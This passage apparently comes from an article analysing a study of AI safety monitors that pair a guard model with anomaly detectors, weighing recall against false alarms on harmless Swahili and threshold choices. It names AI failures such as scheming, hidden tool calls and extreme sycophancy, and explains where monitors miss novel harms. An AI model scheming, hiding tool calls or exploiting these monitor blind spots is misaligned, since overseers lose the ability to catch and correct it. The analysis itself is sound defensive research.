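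The claim doesn't hold for Gemma 2. The smallest model with both detectors averaged 34.8%, while a guard model 13.5 times larger averaged 40.4% without them. The largest Gemma monitor with both detectors also did worse than the middle-sized one, at 40.8% against 45.7%. Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every size and suspect that the largest model needed different ones.

The detectors are still an efficient way to improve a monitor. The Mahalanobis distance reuses activations that the guard model has already computed, and perplexity needs a second model of the same size. A small Qwen monitor with both therefore uses about 3 billion weights per token instead of 32 billion. Adding both detectors also helped the largest Qwen guard model, raising its average from 36.0% to 43.5%.

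### Would more varied harmful examples do as well?

A company's guard model is trained on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's training set contains. Perhaps a harm classifier trained on enough kinds would recognise new ones, and the anomaly detector would be unnecessary.

Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of the test sets into the training data. They first trained seven guard models, each with one of the failures added. Some got better at catching other failures, but that could be because the failures were similar. For example, a model trained on hidden tool calls caught 28.4% of the missing-tools conversations, up from 0.6%.

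Comparing two ways of using the same extra data helps separate the benefit of training on varied failures from the benefit of training on a failure that resembles the one being tested. In the union, a conversation counts as caught if it is flagged by any of six guard models, each trained with a different one of the other failures. In all-but-one, a single guard model trains on all six other failures. Both methods benefit if the tested failure resembles one of the others, but only the all-but-one model learns from all six together, so any lead it has over the union should come from the variety. The next table shows recall on Gemma 2 9B.

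| Failure left out of training | Guard model, no additions | Guard + both detectors, no additions | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
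| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The all-but-one model did much better than the union on scheming and hidden tool calls, but about the same or worse on most of the other failures. It did better on scheming with all six base models tested. On hidden tool calls, it did better with all three sizes of Gemma but not with the two larger Qwen models. With the largest Qwen model, its recall for missing tools was 7.3%, compared with 27.8% for the union. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some new failures, but not reliably enough to depend on.

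The comparison puts variety at a greater disadvantage than the paper acknowledges. Each of the six models in the union has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag as many as 6%, while the all-but-one model flags 1%. This difference isn't trivial, since raising the share of safe conversations that may be flagged from 1% to 2% increased the basic guard model's published average from 38.8% to 44.1%. So where the union and the all-but-one model perform equally, variety may well be helping.

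The averages also weaken the case for anomaly detection. Training on six more kinds of harm raised average recall by 20 points, while adding two detectors raised it by 8. Nearly all the difference between these gains comes from scheming and tool calls. Part of it is explained by the resemblance between the two tool-call sets, and a developer facing a truly new harm might have no similar data to train on. But most new harms probably resemble some old one a little. The researchers didn't add detectors to the all-but-one models, so it isn't clear how much the two gains would overlap.

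The most sobering result is for insecure code, which is unlike anything else in the collection. The all-but-one model caught only 1.9% of it. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a similar pattern among jailbreaks alone. When a classifier was trained on all but one type of jailbreak, it was less likely to detect the omitted type the more distinctive that type was.

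New harmful examples can also make a monitor worse at detecting other harms. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied MTK, an anomaly detector that compares each prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless prompts. They replaced a quarter of the stored harmful prompts with examples of an attack it often missed. On Llama 3, recall on that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on eleven other attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall on the other attacks fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and recall on the newly stored attack fell too.

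### False alarms on harmless Swahili

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 familiar safe conversations into Swahili to measure how often the detectors raised false alarms. The conversations were still harmless, so every alarm was false. The recall figures in the table are the published averages.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
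| Guard + uncertainty score | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding Mahalanobis distance made the monitor flag almost everything in Swahili. Perplexity provided more than half of the total gain in recall but only about a ninth of the added false alarms. A developer with varied users might therefore prefer to use perplexity alone.

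The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector. Its false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and its average recall stayed the same. They take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms after confirming that the material is harmless.

A few examples can have so large an effect because distant points greatly increase the measured spread. Suppose 40,000 safe conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 200 units out along it. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about

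1 + (20 × 200²) / 40,000 = 21.

The standard deviation in that direction is now about 4.6, so the Swahili conversations are about 44 standard deviations from the mean instead of 200. Other conversations that differ in that direction also become less unusual, including any harmful ones in Swahili. None of the seven failures was in Swahili, so the unchanged recall doesn't rule out that the monitor has started to miss harmful Swahili conversations.

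A monitor that treated every Swahili conversation as safe would also get the guard model's perfect score of 0%. The guard model may have done this, since it had flagged none of the insecure code, which was just as new to it. Only a test with harmful Swahili conversations could show whether it understands the language.

### Is one language a fair test?

Every Swahili sentence looks different from the English training data, which makes Swahili a severe test in that respect. But the conversations all differ in the same way, which also makes the test easier, because 20 examples can represent the whole group and a developer knows where to get more. Harmless novelty usually comes in many small varieties, such as a new file format or an unfamiliar hobby, and somebody may have to notice each one, check it and add examples.

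*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* shows that the problem extends beyond languages. The paper retested JailDAM, the autoencoder for images and text, and confirmed that it separated attacks from harmless inputs of the kind it had learned from. Adding harmless medical questions about images and harmless instructions without images lowered AUROC by more than 20 points. JailDAM treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of an attack, but the average error was slightly higher for the medical questions (0.166) than for the attacks (0.158). The average for familiar harmless inputs was 0.099.

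A better test of how monitors handle harmless novelty would pair each failure with a harmless counterpart. An assistant could report honestly that a tool call had failed, write secure code for the same programming requests, or plan a helpful answer in visible reasoning. Some users also encode harmless messages as puzzles. MOOD includes no such pairs. Adding the detectors raises recall on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 70.0%, but it is unclear how many of the extra alarms come from signs of harm and how many from odd formatting that a harmless prompt might share.

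### What the 1% threshold leaves out

All these recall figures assume that a false positive rate of 1% is acceptable. The base-rate calculation for intrusion detection implies that this rate would overwhelm a large service with false alarms. At a stricter 0.5%, the averages in the appendix show that the guard model's recall was 33.7%, and adding both detectors raised it only to 35.5%. The gain was much larger at 2%, where adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised recall from 44.1% to 56.3%. On this evidence, the detectors help least at the low false positive rates that a busy service needs.

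These small differences are uncertain. The threshold depends on the 22 or so highest-scoring conversations among 2,160 safe ones, so the actual false positive rate could easily be between 0.6% and 1.4%. The appendix also gives a different result from the main text for the guard model with both detectors at a 1% false positive rate, 44.8% instead of 45.7%.

A more serious omission is that the 1% covers only familiar conversations. Suppose a share p of a service's harmless traffic is as unfamiliar as Swahili was. With both detectors, the overall false positive rate is then

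0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.978 × p,

which reaches 2% when p is only about 1%. A developer willing to accept that many false alarms could instead lower the guard model's threshold until it flagged 2% of familiar conversations. Its average recall would be 44.1%, almost the same as the 45.7% with the detectors. The detectors are worth their cost only if unfamiliar harmless traffic is rare, or if developers keep adding examples of it.

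A monitor can raise more false alarms than intended when ordinary users' prompts differ from those used to set its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions, and then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Across four language models, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, and a perplexity detector flagged 12.2% to 17.4%. A trained probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%, so harm classifiers can have this problem too. The thresholds came from only 200 prompts, but chance doesn't explain most of the excess, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when its threshold was set with equally small samples of real users' prompts.

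Resetting the thresholds to allow 5% false alarms on real traffic lowered recall. For MTK on Llama 2, average recall over twelve kinds of attack dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. At 1% false alarms, none of the four detectors that read a model's internals averaged more than 41.6% recall on any of the language models, although average AUROC was as high as 0.96. The attacks were published ones, designed by people who weren't trying to evade the detectors. MOOD's recall would probably also fall if its thresholds were set using real traffic.
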